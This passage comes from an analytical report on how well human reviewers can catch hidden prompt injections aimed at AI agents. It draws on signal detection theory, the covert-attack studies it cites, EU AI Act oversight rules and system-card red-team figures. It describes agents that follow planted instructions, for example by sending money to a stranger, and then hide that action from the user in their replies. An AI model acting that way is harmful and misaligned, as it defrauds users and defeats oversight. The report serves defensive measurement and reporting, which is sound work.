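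The paper's abstract says that people "easily recognize such content" and cites accuracy of over 95.75%. That figure comes from the warned readers, but the content moderators who would have to catch such posts may be more like the unwarned readers. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers could randomly warn half of a large group, then show everyone the same mix of harmful and harmless posts and ask the same question.

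### Supervising an agent

Automation bias can also lead overseers of AI systems to miss attacks. In a 1999 simulated flight experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, these participants missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without the aid. A filter that catches most prompt injections could have the same effect on the person who checks what gets through.

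Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who supervised an agent on websites with dark patterns. These are designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent on eight others, and every website contained one dark pattern. When supervising, participants watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. They did not know that the study was about manipulation.

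The paper reports that people avoided the manipulations better when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in only ten, with ties at 100% in four and worse avoidance in two. Some gains were large. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the harmful default settings, compared with 33% of people working alone. But only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a percentage by about nine points.

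Participants could avoid a manipulation without noticing it. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "no" 66% of the time after supervising and 59% after working alone. With 176 answers in each condition, this gap could be chance, but their comments suggest a reason for it. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it made its choices.

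Supervisors probably avoided some of the manipulations because of the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst in the tasks with those five, avoiding between 25% and 82% of the manipulations, compared with at least 91% in every other task.

These manipulations were aimed at human users and mostly in plain view, and the participants watched recordings, so the percentages don't apply to prompt injection. The study is better evidence that outcomes can improve without the overseer becoming more aware, which researchers would miss if they counted only failed attacks.

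### One attack in a thousand

Suppose one input in 1,000 contains an attack, and a reviewer flags 90% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. This reviewer has a d′ of about 2.9 and would be right 98% of the time in a two-way forced choice. Out of 100,000 inputs, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 that contain attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer spends more than nine hours on alarms for every attack found.

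After dozens of false alarms in a row, most people would want stronger evidence before raising another. Signal detection theory gives the criterion with the lowest total cost:

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (pR)] / d′

Here k is how many standard deviations the criterion is above the average clean input, p is the share of inputs that contain attacks, and R is how many times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The table shows what a reviewer with the same eyesight would do at three values of R, if the evidence from clean inputs and from attacks follows bell curves of equal width.

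| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 590 times | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 50 times | 67% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Equally bad | 18% | 0.007% | 74% |

The original hit rate of 90% therefore makes sense only for someone who considers a missed attack almost 600 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for the organisation, since one attack could empty a bank account. But the reviewer loses time to false alarms, while most of the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else, so the reviewer's own R could be much lower. The figures in the last row are rough because they depend on the extreme tail of the curve. Even so, they show that a reviewer with excellent eyesight could let most attacks through without being careless.

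An organisation can move the criterion back by making false alarms less disruptive, for example by sending alarms to a second person who can quickly dismiss the false ones. It can also use software to select riskier inputs for review, which raises p. If one input in 20 contained an attack, almost half of the original reviewer's alarms would be real.

### Two findings to record

A team that has tested a manipulation on people should record separately whether people could see it and whether overseers noticed it at work. To claim that people could not see it, the team needs results from the forced-choice procedure described earlier, with trained and warned participants. The claim that overseers did not notice it at work requires testing them as they do their usual job, with no special warning and with manipulations about as rare as they normally are.

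Evans and colleagues offer a model for the second kind of test. A team could slip harmless manipulations into overseers' ordinary work over several months and count how many the overseers report, along with false alarms on unaltered inputs. Planting 50 items takes 5,000 inputs at a rate of one per 100 and 50,000 at one per 1,000, so most teams will have to use a higher rate than overseers really face and disclose this. The overseers should agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when. Afterwards, the team should ask the overseers what they noticed but didn't report, then show them the same items again with a warning. If the overseers now find the items easily, the instructions were visible and they had overlooked them.

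Planting test items measures how well overseers perform but may not help them improve. According to its subtitle, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such items, called catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

If people can't see an instruction even when warned, more training or time won't help under the same viewing conditions, and the organisation needs software or a different view of the file. If they can see it but didn't notice it at work, a warning, fewer distractions or fewer false alarms might be enough. Findings about what overseers notice at work also go out of date faster, because one security bulletin describing the manipulation could change what they notice by the next day.

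## State what human oversight covers

If a company tells its customers that "a person reviews what the model reads", the statement could be literally true even if the reviewer had no chance of finding a hidden instruction. For it to be true in the sense customers will understand, the reviewer has to see the same content as the model and be able to detect the manipulation in it. The company also has to know how often reviewers detect manipulations in ordinary work, when they are busy and attacks are rare.

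Even then, the reviewer needs a way to stop the model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The conditions above mostly concern epistemic access, or knowing what is going on. A reviewer who reads the file an hour after the agent has sent the email may know what happened but can no longer prevent it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control" when organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

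The company can correct its sentence by changing either the wording or the review. The examples below use invented numbers.

### A document assistant

An assistant summarises contracts, and a reviewer opens each PDF in an ordinary viewer before the assistant acts on it. If the model also receives text extracted from the file, the reviewer and the model don't see the same content. The quickest correction is to say so:

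A reviewer reads each document as displayed and does not see any undisplayed text that the model receives.

If the company shows reviewers the extracted text as well, and then tests them at work, it can claim more:

Before the assistant acts, a reviewer sees each page beside the text extracted from it, with the differences marked. Over three months we planted harmless instructions in 50 of 5,000 documents. Reviewers reported 31 of the 50 (62%) and 4% of the unaltered documents. We have not tested changes to image pixels.

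With only 50 planted instructions, the true detection rate could be between about 48% and 74%. A figure of 62% looks worse in a brochure than "a person reviews what the model reads", but customers can see from it that they need another safeguard for the instructions reviewers miss.

### A browsing agent that shows only its answer

When someone asks an agent to compare hotels and sees only its final answer, nobody reviews what the model reads. A planted instruction could be in large black letters and still go unseen, because the user never opens the page. The user can notice the attack only if the answer shows signs of it, so an attacker can also hide the attack by getting the agent to leave its harmful action out of the answer.

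*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that scored both harm and concealment. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew the target action, advantages real attackers often lack, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

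A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An automated judge scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the judge, 7 used only the program, and 2 used only the judge. In the 7 scenarios without the judge, an attack could count as a success without being scored for concealment.

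No panel of people judged whether a user would have noticed. Participants read the replies as attackers, to decide which attempts to submit. They submitted about 68,000, and the attempts they did not submit counted as failures in the success rates.

The judge's criteria also differ from what a user might notice. In one published example, the agent runs a planted command, and the judge gives the highest marks to a reply that presents the command as a helpful action. The user could learn from that reply that the command ran, but not where it came from, so "concealed" can mean that a reply hides the injection but not the action.

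Agents often took the harmful action without giving a reply that passed the judge's criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only about 24% of the time.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, published in August, use a stricter definition. A successful attack is *covert* if the final reply reveals neither the injected task nor its effects, and *overt* if it reveals either. Their covert success rate (CSR) and overt success rate (OSR) are shares of all attempts, so they add up to the attack success rate (ASR):

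ASR = CSR + OSR

In one covert example, the user asked for the month's total spending. The agent also sent money to a stranger but reported only the total. In an overt example, the agent began its reply to the same question by saying that it had updated the user's password.

Two attacks on LLaMA-3.3-70B each succeeded in about 32% of attempts, but one had a covert success rate of 2.6% and the other 23.8%. A user who reads replies carefully would therefore have a chance of noticing most of the first attack's successes but few of the second's.

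GPT-4o labelled the replies. To check its labels, two human annotators labelled 500 successful attacks and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted 201 as covert, compared with 198 for GPT-4o. The close totals are reassuring, although disagreements in opposite directions could cancel out. Lee and colleagues did not test ordinary users.

GPT-4o was also given the attacker's goal, which a user would not have. It was told to label a reply overt if, for example, the reply mentioned a web address that came only from the injection. A user skimming the reply could easily miss that address. If the labels are right, the covert success rate is therefore a lower limit on how often users who see only the reply would miss a successful attack. Some might still find out later, for instance from a bank statement.

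Lee and colleagues also tested defences, including Task Shield, software that checks each proposed action against the user's request. The table shows results for the attack they designed to be covert. The covert shares are calculated from their success rates.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Task Shield | Share of these that were covert | Attacks that succeeded with Task Shield | Share of these that were covert |
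|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 65% | 11% | 96% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32% | 73% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 47% | 4% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 48% | 80% | 20% | 89% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but a larger share of those that got through were covert. With Qwen3-235B, a user who read every reply perfectly could have caught only about 4% of the successful attacks. If the software and the user missed attacks independently, the covert success rate for this model would be 7.3%, but the measured rate was 10.75%. A company that relies on both should test them together. Some of these shares are based on few attacks (GPT-4o-mini had only 38 successes with Task Shield), and the models are old, so the exact shares matter less than the tendency of the software and the user to miss the same attacks.

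Dziemian and colleagues point out that most agents also offer a log of their actions, but consider the logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. That is plausible, although they did not test it. A company that wants credit for its log should measure how many users open it and what they find there. Otherwise, it could write:

The user sees only the agent's final answer, and no person checks the pages it reads. In our tests, planted instructions led to a harmful action in 4% of attempts. In three quarters of those cases, the answer gave no sign of the action. The agent needs the user's approval to make a payment. The approval screen takes the recipient and amount from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

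The last two sentences would be misleading if the agent wrote the text on the approval screen.

### An image-moderation queue

A model scores uploaded pictures, and human moderators look at the doubtful ones. If someone alters a banned picture so that the model confidently calls it harmless, it may never reach a moderator. The share of altered pictures that moderators catch is then

share caught = share that reach a moderator × share of those that the moderator catches

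The company also needs to decide what counts as a catch. A moderator who sees an obviously violent photograph will remove it whether or not they notice the perturbation that misled the model. The overseer has then corrected the model's decision without detecting the manipulation. The statement should report these outcomes separately:

Moderators see the pictures that the model scores as doubtful and a random 1% of the rest, and they usually look at each for about four seconds. We added 200 altered pictures that break our rules to the upload stream, without publishing them. Eighteen reached a moderator. Moderators removed 15 of these and reported signs of alteration in two.

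The moderators removed 83% of the altered pictures they saw, but only 7.5% of all 200. If the company published only the first figure, readers would think the queue is far safer than it is. More training for moderators would barely help, since even perfect moderators would have removed only the 18 they saw. A larger random sample would help more because the model's score doesn't affect which pictures are in it.

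### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor the system's operation, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system.

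Article 14 sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or perceptual threshold, and it does not expressly require overseers to see what the model receives. Its closest numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave guidance on meeting the requirements for later. Many document assistants and browsing agents may fall outside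 the high-risk category.

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes "effective" oversight to mean involvement that improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. On that reading, a reviewer who can't perceive an instruction doesn't provide effective oversight against it. But this interpretation doesn't include a numerical threshold either.

Regulators could ask for measured detection rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) already uses signal detection theory to analyse the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, and similar measures would work for manipulated inputs. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with people, which take far more resources. The statement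 "A person reviews what the model reads" would satisfy a checklist. A reasonable compromise would be to require tests with people only where a company relies on human review to stop serious harm.

### "Subliminal" in Article 5

Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The perceptual term "subliminal" applies here to influence on a person, whereas a hidden instruction influences the model without its human overseer noticing. White text that makes an assistant forward emails isn't subliminal in this sense, because it influences the assistant and not the reader.

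The EU AI Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques". The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe stimuli "too brief or subtle to be noticed", such as words flashed during a video or speech masked by other sounds. But their examples also include misdirection, which draws attention away from something people could otherwise see. The guidelines thus use "subliminal" both for what people can't perceive and for what they don't notice, much as papers on AI use "invisible".

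The guidelines set no measurable threshold either. Authorities should consider the likely effect on an "average" individual in the targeted group, although they may also look at specific people. This benchmark comes from consumer law. According to a footnote, it is "not a statistical test" there, and nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers would be affected. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

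A perceptual threshold would not settle most cases under Article 5. Under the guidelines, the prohibition can cover techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, and a stimulus that nobody notices is lawful under this article unless it meets the conditions on distorted behaviour and harm. A perturbation that biases people's judgement of a photograph, as in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, is closer to the article's subject than a hidden instruction is. But a shift of a few percentage points in choices that felt arbitrary falls far short of showing significant harm.

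### How much credit inspection should get

A strict auditor might give human inspection no credit against manipulations below the threshold. At the 55% bound suggested earlier, a reviewer who flags 2% of clean pages flags about 3% of altered ones. Most of those catches are due to chance, and an organisation that counts them as a safeguard may decide that it doesn't need a filter. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible, and unaided inspection for these manipulations is a good example.

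The opposing view is that reviewers rarely have to work unaided. Gaube and colleagues' own definition of oversight allows for technological support, and software can show a reviewer undisplayed text in plain black letters. Suppose ten of 10,000 documents contain an instruction below the perceptual threshold, and software flags eight of those ten and 5% of the harmless documents. The table compares three ways of checking the documents.

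| Method | Attacks stopped | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, at the 55% bound | 0.3 on average | 200 |
| Software blocks everything it flags | 8 | 500 |
| Reviewer judges the text that the software reveals | 7 | 25 |

In the last row, the reviewer doesn't find any of the instructions. They let through one attack that the software would have blocked, but they also release 475 harmless documents. This is useful because few organisations could keep a filter that blocks one document in twenty. But it depends on the reviewer recognising seven of the eight revealed instructions, which an organisation would have to measure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that aids such as training and confidence scores have helped overseers only inconsistently, so having a tool isn't evidence that people use it well.

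The strict auditor is right about looking at the page alone. Combining inspection with tools can work, as the opposing view holds, provided that the organisation has tested the combination on the kind of manipulation in question. For example, a tool that compares extracted text with the page cannot detect a perturbation spread across a photograph. If the organisation has no clean copy to compare and no other tool that exposes the change, inspection should not count as a way to detect it.

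That zero shouldn't apply to checks on what the agent does, such as the phone call to a vendor mentioned at the start or an accountant's weekly check for unfamiliar payees. An organisation can claim credit for these checks if it measures how often they stop the harm and doesn't describe them as reviews of what the model reads.

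## Report visibility in red-team results

Much of the evidence about planted instructions comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI developers publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI give detailed figures on how often planted instructions work, but none on whether a person could have seen them.

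### What system cards report

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 breaks down prompt injection results by the agent's task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The safeguards are programs that look for injected instructions and, for browsing, also block risky actions.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
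|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Anthropic introduces these tests with the example of an email containing hidden text, but does not measure how visible the planted content was in any test. In the browsing tests, the model encountered the attacks "via screenshots or page reads". Only a page read can include text that the browser never drew, but the card combines the results for the two.

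OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,810 attacks came from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions. This card doesn't state how visible the attacks were either. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues described, concealment applied to the agent's reply, not the planted text.

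A company that has people review its documents can't tell from the 8.5% whether those reviewers would help. They might stop most of the successful attacks if the instructions were in large black letters, but they would stop none by looking at the page if the text wasn't displayed.

### Stealthiness scores

Some red-teaming software does score how well an attack hides, but from whom matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, define "stealthiness" as imperceptibility to "content filters or anomaly detectors". They suggest measuring it by how similar the attack is to harmless text, or by perplexity:

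PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁))

Here t₁ to tₙ are the words or word fragments of the attack, and p is the probability that a reference language model assigns to each one based on those before it. If each one had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Perplexity is a reasonable way to estimate whether a gibberish filter would flag an instruction, but measuring it doesn't involve any people. It depends only on the text, so a sentence gets the same score in black letters, white letters or an undisplayed comment. A string of zero-width characters would probably score as very unnatural even though nobody can see it.

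Perplexity might still help predict whether people recognise an instruction they can read. Physicians were much less likely to note a plausible stray sentence in a radiology report than a line from *Doctor Who*. Researchers could test whether planted sentences with lower perplexity escape notice more often. Until someone does, low perplexity shows only that the wording is predictable to a language model.

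### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of the first condition comes from a study that reported 89% success for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response per request, while the new method got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the study's figures don't show which method is better.

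Readers can't reliably use the attack success rate for one number of attempts to calculate the rate for another. According to the news site VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards in one screen-based test succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others.

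The choice of attacks also matters. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate against it on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to the news site The Decoder. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model and benchmark. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed the test so that an older model answered some requests.

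Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection, and tested Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on. The gap suggests that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better, but the different set-ups could account for part of it. The figures don't show which model is safer from instructions that people can't see.

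The second condition concerns the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for a single attempt, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge counts and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If h and f are 90% and 30% for one system and 76% and 16% for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The systems would seem to differ when only the judge's errors do.

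A test of whether people can see an instruction can wrongly classify a visible instruction as hidden or a hidden one as visible. Two teams' rates of hidden instructions are comparable only if the teams used the same level (detecting, reading or recognising), similar observers and viewing conditions, and the same bound. If trained observers couldn't detect 2% of one team's attacks and busy staff didn't report 6% of another's, the second team hasn't necessarily found more hidden instructions.

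### Matching the claim to the evidence

A team also needs to know which claims its results support. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) propose rules for deciding this for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Their probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998.

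They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish in the same position, font and colour. The probe could not reliably tell the malicious banners from the gibberish ones, so it may have learned to detect banners of any kind. On instructions planted in text, a classifier that used four simple facts, including how much longer the prompt had become, scored a perfect 1.000. The probe, which used more than 100,000 measurements of the model's internal activity, scored 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text.

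Under Li and colleagues' rules, a paper with these results may claim that "the probe distinguishes clean from this attack surface on this split", but not that the probe detects malicious content or that it ignores content. With 20 test cases, an interval such as 0.327 to 0.647 includes both chance and moderate ability, so they read it as a failure to rule out chance, not as evidence of equivalence to chance.

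The same approach works for claims about visibility.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on pixel change | "No colour value changed by more than 8 steps" | "Imperceptible" |
| Low perplexity | "The wording is predictable to a language model" | "People won't notice it" |
| Identical renderings | "Not displayed in this program at the zoom levels we compared" | "Invisible to users" |
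| A forced choice whose interval includes 50% | "We did not find that these viewers could tell" | "Viewers could not tell" |
| A passed equivalence test on pooled images | "On average, viewers like these pick the altered image less than 55% of the time" | "Each image is hidden" |
| No reports from reviewers at work | "Reviewers did not report it" | "Reviewers could not have seen it" |

The rules should limit critics too. A failed equivalence test doesn't, on its own, support the wording "people can see the change".

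### A reporting form

The form below collects what a reader needs to judge a claim about hidden instructions, using an invented case. An assistant decides on refunds from customers' photographs of damaged goods, and a claims handler can check the photographs. The red team adds faint lettering to 500 photographs, telling the assistant to approve a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

| Field | Entry | Reason for the field |
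|---|---|---|
| Path to the overseer | Original photograph, opened in a browser | Shows what the handler had a chance to see |
| Path to the model | Photograph shrunk to 1,568 pixels on its longer side; no text extracted; model cannot zoom | Shrinking can remove lettering or make it easier to read |
| Level tested | Detecting | People may detect lettering that they can't read |
| Observers | Adults with normal or corrected eyesight, trained on examples with feedback | Untrained or tired viewers would miss more |
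| Viewing conditions | Laptop at full brightness, zoom up to 400%, 20 seconds per pair | A finding at 100% zoom doesn't cover a handler who zooms in |
| Test design | Forced choice between altered and clean copies; 160 people per photograph; successful photographs that pass retested on 400 new people each | Answers such as "both look the same" would mix eyesight with caution |
| Bound | Below 60% correct for each photograph, fixed in advance | Readers can see how much visibility the team accepts |
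| d′ with interval | 0.05 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.11), pooled over the retested photographs; the most visible one scored 54% correct | The interval shows how much ability the data leave open |
| Model version | Exact version, settings and date; this version answered every request | Services can change models or settings without the user noticing |
| Success rate | Model followed 200 of 500 (40%), one attempt each; 100 passed the human test (20%); 10 did both (2%) | Only the last figure counts successful hidden instructions |
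| Clean inputs | Model wrongly approved 3 of the 500 clean copies and handled 97% of ordinary claims correctly; viewers found 94% of the slightly stronger test items | Shows that the model was working and that the human test could reveal a difference |

The model field is easy to get wrong. In the first coding test in the Fable 5.1 card, a safety filter redirected 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the 9.26% figure measures the product more than the model. Anthropic also reports that Gray Swan mislabelled some runs in earlier cards as "without thinking" when the model had been able to reason before it answered.

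The clean-input field guards against mistaking more refusals or lower capability for improved safety. OpenAI notes this problem in *GPT‑Red* (2026), its account of an attack model built to test its other models.

### Why 40% and 20% do not make 8%

If a team published only the first two success rates, readers might multiply them. Here that would give 8% (40% of 20%), or 40 photographs, but the team found ten.

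| | Passed the human test | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model followed the instruction | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Model did not follow it | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Multiplying works only if the model is equally likely to follow instructions that people can and can't see. Here it followed 47.5% of the photographs that failed the human test and 10% of those that passed. The correct calculation is

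P(hidden and followed) = P(followed) × P(hidden, if followed)

which is 40% × 5%, or 2%. Without the individual results, a reader who knows only the two rates can conclude that the answer is somewhere between 0% and 20%.

The items that succeed are often the more visible ones, because stronger contrast and larger letters help the model as well as people. Many of the 90 photographs that passed the human test and had no effect on the model probably contained lettering too faint for either to read. The reverse could happen if a test set mixed undisplayed text in PDFs with legible text in pictures, and the model received only the extracted text. It would then follow the hidden instructions and miss the visible ones, and multiplying would make the risk look smaller than it is.

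A pooled human test can't show which successful items are hidden. Suppose nobody can see the lettering in 460 photographs and everybody can see it in the other 40. Viewers would be right 54% of the time on average, which is below the 55% bound suggested earlier. If the model followed only those 40, every successful attack would be visible to people, even though the set as a whole passed.

Testing each photograph separately lets some visible ones pass by luck. With 160 viewers, a photograph passes if at most 85 of them are right, so one that people detect 60% of the time will pass about 5% of the time. If all 200 photographs that the model followed were that visible, about ten would still pass, which is the number the team found. The retest on new people matters for this reason. The first test also wrongly fails about one in five photographs that nobody can see, so the true rate could be slightly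 above 2%. Sampling adds more uncertainty, since with ten successes in 500, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 4%.

### Cost and a cheaper tier

The first human test in this case takes 80,000 judgements. At an assumed 15 pence each, they cost £12,000, and a bound of 55% would cost nearly four times as much. If the team wants only the final rate, it can run the model first and drop the 300 photographs that had no effect, which cuts the cost to £4,800.

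The team can then show each remaining photograph to 20 people and drop those that at least 16 get right. A photograph on which everyone is guessing would be dropped only 0.6% of the time, while one that people detect 90% of the time would be dropped 96% of the time. If 160 of the 200 are dropped, the other 40 need 140 more viewers each, and the total falls to 9,600 judgements, or £1,440. The retest adds £600. The team gives up the 20% figure for the full set, but that figure has little practical use on its own.

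Many teams won't do even that much, so the form should have a less demanding tier, marked "screened, not tested", for teams that do only the screening step of the procedure recommended earlier. Screening can't show that a faint instruction is hidden, so the strongest wording it supports is "we found no visible change in screening".

As an even easier first step, developers could divide the successful attacks in a system card into those in undisplayed text, those in faint or very small text, and those in plain view. Anyone with the test files could identify the first group largely with software, and would need to test people only to divide the second group further. Even a rough division would show readers how much a person could help by checking the page.

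Some developers already pay for human studies when they consider a risk serious enough. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether people without scientific training got more help from its model than from a rival, Kimi K3, in planning work on a dangerous virus. Ten people used each model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical significance. One participant accounted for about 85% of one group's combined score, and the report shows individual scores as well as averages. A visibility study should likewise report results for each item and each observer.

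### What to withhold

An attacker could use a complete form to design hidden instructions. The most useful details would be the contrast and letter size at which a named model reads text that people miss, especially alongside the photographs that passed both tests. Details of how a particular company's reviewers work would also help, since an attacker who knows the reviewers never zoom in can choose fainter lettering.

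Vision scientists have published human thresholds for decades, so keeping them secret would achieve little. The combination of human and model thresholds is the sensitive part. A team can publish its method, observers, bound, d′ and final rate while withholding the exact strength of the lettering and the successful files. It can send both to the developer and release them once the developer has fixed the weakness.

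There are precedents for withholding such details. The experts who wrote the scoring guide for Reflection's study left out several key items so that the guide wouldn't be hazardous. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers can't access the abilities GPT‑Red gained in training.

Withholding the images also makes it easier to exaggerate results. A team could test people on the faintest images and the model on the boldest, and nobody outside would know. An independent evaluator should receive the full set and confirm that the human and model results come from the same files. The team can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When the team releases the files later, readers can use the code to check that they are the ones it tested.
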